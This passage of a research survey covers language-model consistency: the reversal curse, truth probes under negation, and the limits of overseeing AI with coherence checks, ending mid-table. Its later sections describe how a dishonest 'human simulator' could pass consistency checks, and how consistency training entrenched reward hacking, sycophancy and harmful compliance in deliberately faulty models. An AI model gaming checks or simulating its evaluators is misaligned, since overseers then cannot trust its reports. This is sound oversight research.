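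When Wang and Sun gave the entities ordinary two-part names, like a first name and surname, accuracy on the reversals fell to 0.0%. They suggest two causes. A transformer recognizes "Mary Stone" in its lower layers when reading the name but assembles it in its upper layers when predicting it, and may never connect the two. Similar names also interfere with each other, because training on one person changes what the network stores about another. A design that predicts an entity's internal representation instead of its name overcame much of the problem, but Wang and Sun had to build the locations of those representations into the design.

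Name length also mattered in a pretrained model. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) invented 100 married couples and trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on who each woman's husband was. When they added sentences with no new information, such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob", the model correctly answered about 50% of questions like "Who is Bob's wife?", compared with almost none without them. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the "names" were single numbers, but only 10% when names were split into three tokens.

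This result is less like learning to reverse because the added sentences already link the word "wife" to Alice, so the model only has to substitute "Bob" for "Alice's husband". The model also learned a shortcut of repeating the final name in the question, which led it to call Bob his own wife. When Ma and colleagues used the simpler sentence "the name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversals and took the shortcut in about 60% of cases.

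In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 1,000 families of ten people and left the facts about fathers and mothers out of half of them. The network could work out those facts from the others, since if Carl is Bob's son, Bob is Carl's father. Whether the network succeeded depended on the training run.

All 27 networks fitted their training data perfectly. Those with little or no penalty on large weights failed on the missing facts. With stronger penalties, some got nearly all of them right while others still failed. One of the failed networks scored below 40%, about what it would get by using the family name to narrow the answer to three fathers and then guessing.

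In the middle layers of a successful network, a single matrix $M$ for each relation linked the vectors for a subject $s$ and an object $o$. The fact was true where the score $s^\top M o$ was high. This arrangement covers the inverse relation automatically, because

$$s^\top M o = o^\top M^\top s$$

so flipping the matrix for "husband" gives one for "wife". When Kim and colleagues edited one fact in such a network, the related facts changed with it. In a network without this structure, the edit stayed isolated.

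Changing what the network has to predict also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested training that hides words anywhere in a sentence, so the network must sometimes predict A from B. On the dataset with 20 relations, this raised accuracy on the missing reversals from near 0% to 99.5% or more. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, with half the facts reversed in training, BERT reached 86.4% and a four-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 45.0%. When the training never hid A, accuracy fell to 0%.

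The networks' internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a consistent step from one to the other. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from a step to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the networks probably store the two directions as separate entries, though the classifier could have missed a more complicated connection.

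The table compares the training data and the outcomes. Except where it states otherwise, the networks learned by predicting the next word or symbol.

| Study | What training included | Result on the missing reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | 30 other facts in both orders | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | 99% of the reversals | Near 0% |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues, hidden words | 99% of the reversals | 99.5% to 100% |
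| Wang and Sun, two-part names | Five eighths of the entities in both directions | 0.0% |
| Wang and Sun, single symbols | Five eighths of the entities in both directions | Mean reciprocal rank 0.81 to 0.98 |
| Kim and colleagues | Half the families complete | From about guessing to nearly 100%, depending on the run |
| Ma and colleagues | No reversals, but sentences like "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" | About 50% |

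The amount of reversed data explains little of the variation. Whether the network represented an entity the same way when reading its name as when predicting it mattered more.

A model may also have stored a reversed fact that it cannot produce. Kim and colleagues cite *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) as evidence that models that fail open questions can succeed on multiple-choice ones, where the answer is in the prompt. Yes-or-no consistency checks also put both names in the prompt, so they may miss failures that open questions would reveal.

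### New combinations of logical operators

A network may learn to handle "not" and "and" separately, yet fail on "not (p and q)". *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) tests for this by excluding whole patterns of operators from training and then including them in the test. It compares transformers, LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), and graph networks, which receive the structure of each formula directly.

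The networks did worst on unseen patterns with a negated operator. For example, they failed to apply "not" to "exactly one of p and q" when they had never seen that operator negated. The graph networks and LSTMs did better than the standard transformer on unseen patterns, but they too did worse on patterns with a negated operator than on those without one.

These networks are small, and current models can do much better when they reason in writing, as GPT-5.4 did on stacked negations in Gu and Chen's tests.

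Another way to prepare a model for new combinations is to train it on rules from which all the others follow. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, criticize earlier synthetic training sets for using a few hand-picked rules, such as implication alone. They built theirs from the axioms of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that every valid rule in this logic can be derived from its axioms in several steps. Morishita's team filled the rules with random content, such as "if an earthquake occurs, the year ends", so a model could not rely on its knowledge of the world.

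Models trained on these examples did better than untrained ones on other synthetic rule sets and on EntailmentBank. For the comparison between rule sets, training included a few examples from the new set, since one step in one set may take several in another. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could use the new rules immediately. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a derivation exists for every valid conclusion, but a network still has to find and chain the steps. The facts were also in the prompt, which removes the obstacle behind the reversal curse.

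### Rules and word patterns

A network that has learned a rule should apply it to new cases but not to cases where the rule does not hold. Equivalence is the best candidate for a rule BERT learned, with 98% precision on new facts, but Kassner and colleagues did not report testing whether BERT also applied it where it does not hold. BERT applied symmetry and inversion to new cases, but it had learned to swap subject and object even in relations that run one way.

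*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid reversal of "A is B", so a test that only swaps A and B may reward models for reversing statements that should not be reversed. Reversal tests should therefore include relations that are not symmetric.

Implication and negation looked more like word patterns in these experiments. BERT learned that particular attributes go together, which was enough to handle new mammals and, when there were few attributes, opposites. Negation also failed when "not" appeared without a familiar opposite, when contradictory sentences were in reverse order, and when "not" applied to an operator it had never been paired with. Composition worked only when the data had additional structure.

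The reversal curse fits neither description, because a pretrained model can apply the rule to facts in the prompt and still fail to apply it to facts it has stored. Consistency training might not fix this, since a loss that rewards agreement between "A is B" and "B is A" could lead the network to store a second entry for each trained fact and leave other facts unchanged. Coda-Forno and colleagues propose consistency constraints that link the two internal representations, but leave testing them to future work.

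## Whether a model holds one truth value behind differently worded questions

How far consistency training transfers from one logical relation to others depends on how a model reaches its answers. On the *one-belief* explanation, a model stores a single degree of belief in "a sparrow is an animal" and uses it to answer the plain question, the negated question and questions about what follows from being a bird. Correcting this belief by training on implication would then also correct the answer to the negated question. On the *many-pathways* explanation, the model computes its answer to each type of question separately, so training on implication would change its answers to plain questions but leave its other answers unchanged or make them worse.

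A model can also do some of both. It might recall the fact about sparrows in one place, apply "not" in another, and choose between "yes" and "no" in a third. The versions of Llama-2 that Calanzone and colleagues trained seem to work this way, since one recalled the facts but did not apply "not", and another failed when the answer words changed. Researchers cannot tell from answers alone which step the training altered, so they have looked inside models.

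### Reading truth from activations

Their usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something about a text from the model's activations. To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements labelled true or false and run each one through the model. They record the activations of one layer at the end of the statement as a list $h$ of several thousand numbers. A linear probe learns a weight for each number and computes

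$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe does not change the model. The list of weights $w$ is called a truth direction, because moving the activations along it raises the probe's estimate that the statement is true.

A probe might construct an answer instead of reading one from the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using statements about animals. Their probes separated true from false statements perfectly in Llama-3.1 8B, but hardly better than chance after they replaced the model's weights with random numbers. The probes were therefore reading something the model had learned.

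If a model holds one truth value per statement, a probe that learns from plain statements should also work on negated ones.

### Probes and the word "not"

Early evidence was against models holding one truth value behind differently worded questions. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on late layers of Meta's first LLaMA model to classify plain statements about six topics, such as cities and animals, as true or false. On a seventh topic, scientific facts, the probes were 81–83% accurate. On negated scientific facts, such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing.

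A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same label, so it would be right on only 17% to 19% of the negated facts. The actual scores were between that and chance, so the probes probably relied on a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences but often with falsehood in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

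*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proposes one such feature, how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. In tests on three Llama-2 models, using simple statements about cities, number sizes and Spanish words, probes did better on other datasets when they were trained on statements together with their opposites. For probes trained on cities, most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither contains "not". In the two larger models, probes trained on both were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words.

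In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the earlier failures with two directions. One is a general truth direction, $t_G$. The other, $t_P$, also separates true from false statements but flips its sign when the statement contains a negation. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Leaving out the average activation of each group, the picture is roughly

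$$\begin{aligned}\text{plain statements:}\quad & h \approx \tau\,(t_G + t_P)\\ \text{negated statements:}\quad & h \approx \tau\,(t_G - t_P)\end{aligned}$$

A probe trained on plain statements by comparing the average true and false activations points along $t_G + t_P$. Its score for a negated statement is then

$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \tau\,\bigl(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\bigr)$$

The probe works on negated statements if the general direction is stronger, gives reversed answers if the flipping direction is stronger, and does no better than chance if they are equally strong. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier based on these two directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. In 52 scenarios that were more realistic, the classifier detected lies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79%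 for an ordinary linear probe.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) later found, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. Probes trained on plain statements about cities scored close to 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. The flipping direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, compared with 9% for the general one. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the general direction explained more.

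Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in Llama-2 13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements was opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and finally aligned. This favours a version of the one-belief explanation in which the model first registers the association between Paris and France and then applies "not". But depth does not explain everything, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last nine of 60 layers. Their model was older, and their probes were small neural networks, which can pick up more incidental features than linear probes.

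Newer and larger models seem to represent truth more uniformly. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama-2 7B, four in Llama-3.1 8B, five in Llama-3.1 70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. This is a low bar, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as better than chance. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1 8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so the probes might have scored better a few layers later.

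### Other connectives, inferences and domains

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements, both plain and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1 8B, the probes beat chance on both but did clearly better on "and" for three of the six topics. A comment on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports that probes had never transferred well between "or" statements and other datasets. One possible reason is that a probe can classify "and" statements correctly by detecting a false part anywhere in the sentence, without representing the connective. The same probe would wrongly reject a true "or" statement with one false half.

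Transfer also weakens when the model has to calculate. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions appeared late and never stabilized for statements such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany" and for sums with three operations.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of implication. They placed an affirmed or denied premise before a hypothesis and checked whether a probe's output for the hypothesis changed as it should. The output generally responded to the premise, but it also often changed with irrelevant context. They then moved the premise's activations along the truth direction, measured the effect on the hypothesis, and concluded that such directions help carry information from premise to conclusion. Because the premise was in the prompt, the experiment does not show that a stored belief that sparrows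 are birds influences a stored belief that they are animals.

Researchers disagree about whether one direction covers different domains. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found nearly unrelated directions for different tasks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well, but probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy elsewhere.

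Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both can be right, because general and specialized directions coexist. They trained probes on Llama-3.3 70B with definitions, facts about the world, logical truths, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one type worked on the other four. But these probes were barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the domains together detected this too. So when a probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a common direction that the probe's training data did not isolate.

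How well probes transfer also depends on the form of the question. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on bare statements transferred poorly to prompts that asked whether the statement was correct. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) reports good transfer between short conversations that end in a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones.

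Stored facts can be less sensitive to whether the text is a statement or a question. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), a probe trained to read a fact such as a person's job from biographies worked about equally well on questions, as did a probe trained on questions and tested on biographies. By contrast, the networks that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied probably stored facts and their reversals as separate entries. A statement and a question that both start from the person's name may share a pathway that the reversed question does not use.

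### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that testing for use requires an intervention, such as replacing some activations with those from another input and seeing whether the output changes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone can forecast well by reversing his tips, but the uncle neither believes the reversed forecasts nor acts on them.

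Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses a truth direction by adding it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. They measured how far this moved the model's answer towards the one it gives for true statements. A score of 0% means the intervention had no effect, and 100% means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The table gives results for Llama-2 13B with directions found by logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, and by taking the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

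| Texts used to find the direction | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| City statements | 13% | 77% |
| City statements and their negations | 33% | 85% |
| "Larger than" statements | 28% | 71% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | 7% | 26% |
| Likely and unlikely text, unrelated to truth | 5% | 70% |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but intervening along their directions had very different effects. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on Spanish words but weakened the interventions. The direction from likely and unlikely text may have done well because true Spanish translations are much more probable as text than false ones. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on the direction the probe finds.

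Ying and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1 8B. They steered the model along truth directions while it answered factual questions and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. Directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, but the general direction lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that a general direction may be a blend of specialized ones, and that only the specialized ones affect the output. The general direction also mixed in signals about agreeing with users, which may be why it lowered the odds. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations become readable before they become causal, so partway through training a probe could find a truth value that does not yet influence the answers.

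Even a direction that the model uses may not reflect a single belief. Suppose the model judges "an albatross is an organism" and "an albatross is not an organism" through separate computations, and both record "true" along the same direction. One probe would read both verdicts accurately, although they contradict each other. The shared direction shows that the model records truth in a common format, but the verdicts could still come from separate computations.

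Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how a common format could develop for other reasons. They trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorized the facts and only later learned to separate true from false, because this helped it predict what came next. That incentive doesn't require the network to reconcile a statement with its negation.

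To test whether a model holds a single belief, researchers would have to change the truth value it internally assigns to one statement, then check whether its answers to the negation and to the implied statements change to match. Marks and Tegmark's intervention changed only the truth value assigned to the statement itself.

### Models before and after training

No published study appears to have probed a model for truth before and after training it on a logical relation. Irpan et al. and Gautam et al. trained directly on activations, but to make models ignore misleading prompts.

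The nearest comparison, *Represented but misread* (2026), studied a different kind of training and a different kind of information. It examined what models represent about a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant. Probes on the text worked about as well after post-training as before. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, probes fitted separately to each version became less accurate in four of six model families on at least one collection of texts. From the middle layers on, swapping the activations after the text between the two versions transferred the change in behaviour. Post-training had left the stored information largely intact but changed how the model turned it into an answer.

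If consistency training works the same way, it would change only the last step in answering the trained type of question. A model could then hold one belief about each statement and still show little transfer to other logical relations.

Post-training can also change the truth directions themselves. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of truth and tested them on cases where a model had changed its answer to please the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. If a probe became less accurate after consistency training, then, the model might have lost a common truth value, or it might represent it in a way the old probe no longer detects. Similarly, in *Did you lie?*, lie detectors that read activations did much worse on models trained to lie than on models only prompted to lie.

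A direct test could swap activations between versions of a model from before and after training on implication. If swapping the activations at "sparrow" and "animal" transfers the improvement, training has changed what the model recalls, and answers to the negated question should improve too. If only swapping those at the answer position transfers it, training has changed how the model answers one type of question. The clearest evidence so far that shared structure matters comes from Kim and colleagues' experiments with invented families, where editing one fact changed the related facts only in networks that represented a relation and its inverse together.

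## What partial transfer means for overseeing AI by coherence checks

People often cannot grade a model's answers to hard questions, but they can still check them for contradictions, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr propose in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*.

Coherence checks find mistakes even in models that are far better than any human. The chess program Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a sure loss) to 1 (a sure win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Yet rotating or mirroring 200,000 such positions changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them. In another test, GPT-3.5 was asked to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it switched from refusing bail to granting it when the suspect's criminal record was made worse.

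A tester who finds no contradictions learns much less than one who finds some. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr warn against absolute trust in a future model that passes simple checks. Because nobody can test or train on every relation, they also asked whether improving one relation improves others. As a simple substitute for training, they prompted GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both. Strong violations of negation, where the two probabilities added up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8, fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs. Strong violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases, and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Each rise is only five extra cases, so this is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of transfer either.

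### From passing a check to trusting a model

True answers never conflict, so a model that is always right passes every coherence check. A model that is often wrong should fail some, because it is hard to keep many errors consistent with one another. If so, each check a model passes makes it more likely that the model is reliable.

Consistency training makes passing a coherence check weaker evidence that a model is reliable. If a model learns only the trained relation, it can pass that check while staying unreliable, but held-out checks keep their value. If it becomes more consistent in general, it passes held-out checks too. That is an improvement, but those checks then separate reliable from unreliable models less well, because an unreliable model may have become consistently wrong. The experiments on BERT, Llama-2 and GPT-4o-mini suggest something in between, with consistency improving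 on some untrained relations and worsening on others.

Suppose that half of all models are reliable, and that a tester knows how often reliable and unreliable models pass a certain check. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the pass rate of reliable models divided by that of unreliable ones. The higher the ratio, the more a pass should raise the tester's confidence that a model is reliable. If the ratio is 1, a pass provides no evidence either way.

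| Check | Reliable models that pass | Unreliable models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, training left only a patch | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 76% |
| Held-out, partial transfer | 96% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Held-out, general disposition | 98% | 75% | 1.3 | 57% |
| Trained | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |

The first row shows the values the check would have before any training. If a tester starts out 50% confident that a model is reliable, a pass raises that confidence to 76% before training on the check, but only to 52% afterward. Failures become rarer with training, but they are still strong evidence that a model is unreliable. Unreliable models fail the untrained check 14 times as often as reliable ones (70% against 5%) and the trained check 10 times as often (10% against 1%).

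The table does not include one possible benefit of training, that it may make some unreliable models reliable. If this happens, the tester should start from a figure above 50%, but the tester cannot tell from passes on the trained check whether it has happened.

Passing several checks counts as separate evidence only if the checks are independent. Five independent passes would multiply the odds that a model is reliable by about 320 if it had not been trained on those checks, and by about 1.6 if it had. Real checks overlap, however. A model that answers "no" to everything passes nine of the ten probability checks that Paleka and colleagues use, so one fault can produce all nine passes.

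### Coherent answers that are wrong

Even a general disposition toward consistency would leave a harder problem, because a model could coherently report what people believe instead of what is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI with two components: a predictor of what a security camera will show in a room with a diamond in it, and a reporter that answers people's questions about the room. An honest reporter would translate what the predictor has worked out. A "human simulator" would report what a person watching the video would believe. If people grade the answers using the video, both reporters score equally well in training. Their answers differ when a robber steals the diamond and covers the camera with a convincing fake screen.

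Comparing answers across situations could expose the human simulator. Suppose two robberies are nearly identical, except that in one of them the fake screen later rips on camera. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably describing what people can see, and training could penalize such patterns. To avoid the penalty, the human simulator would have to keep its answers consistent with those it would give in other situations. If the trainers chose these situations at random, there would be far too many to prepare for. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest that answering honestly might then take the least computation.

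They don't think consistency checks are guaranteed to work. A dishonest reporter could play what they call the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers satisfy the checks people can apply. They suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. If such a strategy takes a fixed amount of effort, while translating the AI's knowledge gets harder as the AI grows more complex, cheating eventually becomes easier. They call this argument far from conclusive and think some check may yet give honesty a large advantage. Their standard is also strict, because they want a method that works however training shapes the AI.

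Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and all their labels are right. The model may have learned to predict correctness, or to predict what the engineers would say. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineers to notice. Friedl and colleagues show that if a training method does not distinguish between models that perform optimally in training, and the evaluator makes some mistakes outside training, the method may produce the model that simulates the evaluator.

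Coherence checks would not break this tie if the engineers' mistaken beliefs are coherent. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, not how often it would happen. It also covers only training that depends on the model's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that use the model's activations.

A statement can mislead people even if it follows logically from the truth. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) give an example in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. If tariffs for France will go up 10%, it follows that tariffs will go up 10% for France or some other European countries, but most readers of the second statement would conclude that other countries might be affected. Chan and colleagues argue that training models to conform strictly to formal logic could make them worse at anticipating such conclusions, but they don't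 test this experimentally.

### Keeping some checks informative

Testers can choose checks at random so that a model can't prepare for a few known questions, but random checks often miss rare faults. With a deeper search, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of random positions, so a tester who tried 1,000 random positions would miss the fault 61% of the time. Random selection also helps little if every question tests a relation that training has already covered, because a patch for that relation works on any question of the same form.

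An adversary that searches for contradictions finds more of them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the positions that produced the largest inconsistencies. It found rating changes above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of its positions. They saw a similar effect in a BERT model that predicted human rights violations from the facts of legal cases. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed only predictions that were already close to 50%, but rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

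However, the adversary needs valid checks. Automatic rewording may change the meaning of a case, so the researchers reviewed their reworded cases by hand, which gets harder with more difficult material. It is also unclear whether any adversary can efficiently find the important contradictions in a strong model. If developers train on the cases the adversary finds, those cases also become trained checks. And if a model has a coherent but false account of the world, the adversary will find no contradictions.

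Another option is to keep some relations out of training and use them only for testing. These relations should not follow from the trained ones. Contrapositives, for example, are a poor choice if training covered implication and negation, because they follow from those two. Negation is a demanding test if training has not covered it. Held-out checks also become less informative with reuse. If developers test ten versions of a model on them and release the version with the best score, they have selected for those checks even though training never used them.

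Holding relations back may also make the model less consistent than training on all relevant relations together. Calanzone and colleagues advise training on all of them when in doubt, but that leaves the tester with no logical relation to hold out.

Testers could then look beyond logic and compare a model's stated beliefs with its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, then check whether a nearly rational person could hold that belief and make that decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and separately decides whom to treat. If the treated patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the decisions reflect something that the stated 30% leaves out. This version of the test works only where the true outcomes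 eventually become known.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's underlying belief from many of its responses and uses that estimate to predict the others. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the full estimate's predictive performance. In weaker models, a stated probability summarized the rest of their behaviour much less well, and the underlying belief was less coherently related to their actions. Training a weak model with a consistency loss on its stated probabilities may therefore leave its decisions unchanged.

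### Consistency training on models with known faults

To measure how often unreliable models pass a trained check, researchers need models known to be unreliable. Africa and Mani (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026) built 108 models with deliberate faults by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They applied seven consistency methods and measured whether the faults grew or shrank.

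None of the seven methods enforces a logical relation. They encourage agreement across samples, prompts or answer formats, or train the model on answers that it has chosen, revised or scored itself. One method trains on whichever of three answers the model was most confident in. Another keeps an answer only if it stays the same when the format changes. Two methods, one from Chua and colleagues and one from Irpan and colleagues, train the model to match its answers or activations on misleading prompts to those on clean ones.

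The table shows how often the fault shrank across all seven methods, and how much it changed on average with these last two.

| Fault | Runs in which it shrank | Change, matching answers | Change, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after narrow training, such as on risky financial advice) | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
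| Reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong arithmetic) | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

In Africa and Mani's experiments, the methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. Chua et al. and Irpan et al. had found that sycophancy fell, because their models usually gave sound answers to clean prompts. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their answers to clean prompts often showed the sycophancy that training was supposed to remove.

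Africa and Mani also prove when selecting among answers makes a fault worse. Suppose a method draws several answers and trains on the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be faulty, selection amplifies the fault, and drawing more answers amplifies it further; if they are less likely, selection suppresses it. For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and 40% of those are faulty, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is faulty 30% of the time. The best of three answers scores high unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight, so it is faulty 7/8 × 40% + 1/8 × 20% = 37.5% of the time.

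In the experiments, scores and faults were mostly unrelated, with the fault rate usually varying by less than ten points between the lowest and highest scores. By the theorem, selection should therefore have had little effect. Yet the faults changed a great deal, and in a test on reward hacking, training on a single answer with no selection worked about as well as choosing among many. Africa and Mani think the main cause is that the training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally produce.

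A control supports part of this explanation. Training a model on its single most likely answer to each prompt, with no scoring, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8 points. It lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points, whereas training on the most confident answer raised sycophancy by 4.2 points and training on self-revised answers raised it by 7.8. The scoring and revising steps therefore seem to have caused the increases in sycophancy.

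Africa and Mani suggest that agreement training removes unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers followed one template of praise and confirmation, while reward hacking took many forms. In support, they found that the training answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models instead of one model under different prompts.

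If the same holds for logical relations, training should remove scattered errors, which contradict the model's other answers, and leave or strengthen errors that fit the rest of its beliefs. Nobody has run that experiment. Africa and Mani did not test deception either, but they expect it to be a coherent fault. The models' average score for complying with harmful requests also rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A tester who looked only at reward hacking would have missed this.

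### Finding true answers without labels

Some researchers go further and use consistency to work out which answers are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a model satisfy. Their method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question both "yes" and "no" and trains a probe on the model's activations for the two statements. The probe never receives a correct label, and the model itself does not change. If the probe gives the two statements probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$, its loss is

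$$L = \bigl(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first term enforces negation. The second penalizes answering 50% to everything. That penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for answers of 90% and 10%.

Features other than truth also satisfy this loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the probe can pick up whether a statement agrees with a character in the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that Alice thinks a review is positive. Exactly one of "the review is positive" and "the review is negative" agrees with Alice, so a probe that gives 1 to that statement and 0 to the other has a loss of zero. The same is true for any property that exactly one of the two statements has. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such distracting features in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* by sorting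 the pairs into clusters and normalizing the activations in each cluster separately.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels $D$ for unlabelled examples that maximizes

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

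The sum measures *mutual predictability*, how well a pretrained model can predict each label $y_i$ for example $x_i$ from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradiction this creates, and usually keeps the change if the score improves. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

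The logical part of the score is a simple rule that, for example, stops the model from labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true when it compares two responses. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two such pairs of claims, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless and one about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is. These four claims allow 16 sets of labels, and the logical rule leaves four. In one of those four, honesty is labelled more harmless than lying, but cheating is labelled more harmless than writing correct code. Only mutual predictability gives a higher score to a set that applies the same idea of harmlessness to both pairs.

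The table compares test accuracy after training on different labels, with contrast-consistent search as a further baseline.

| Task | Labels from people or the benchmark | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
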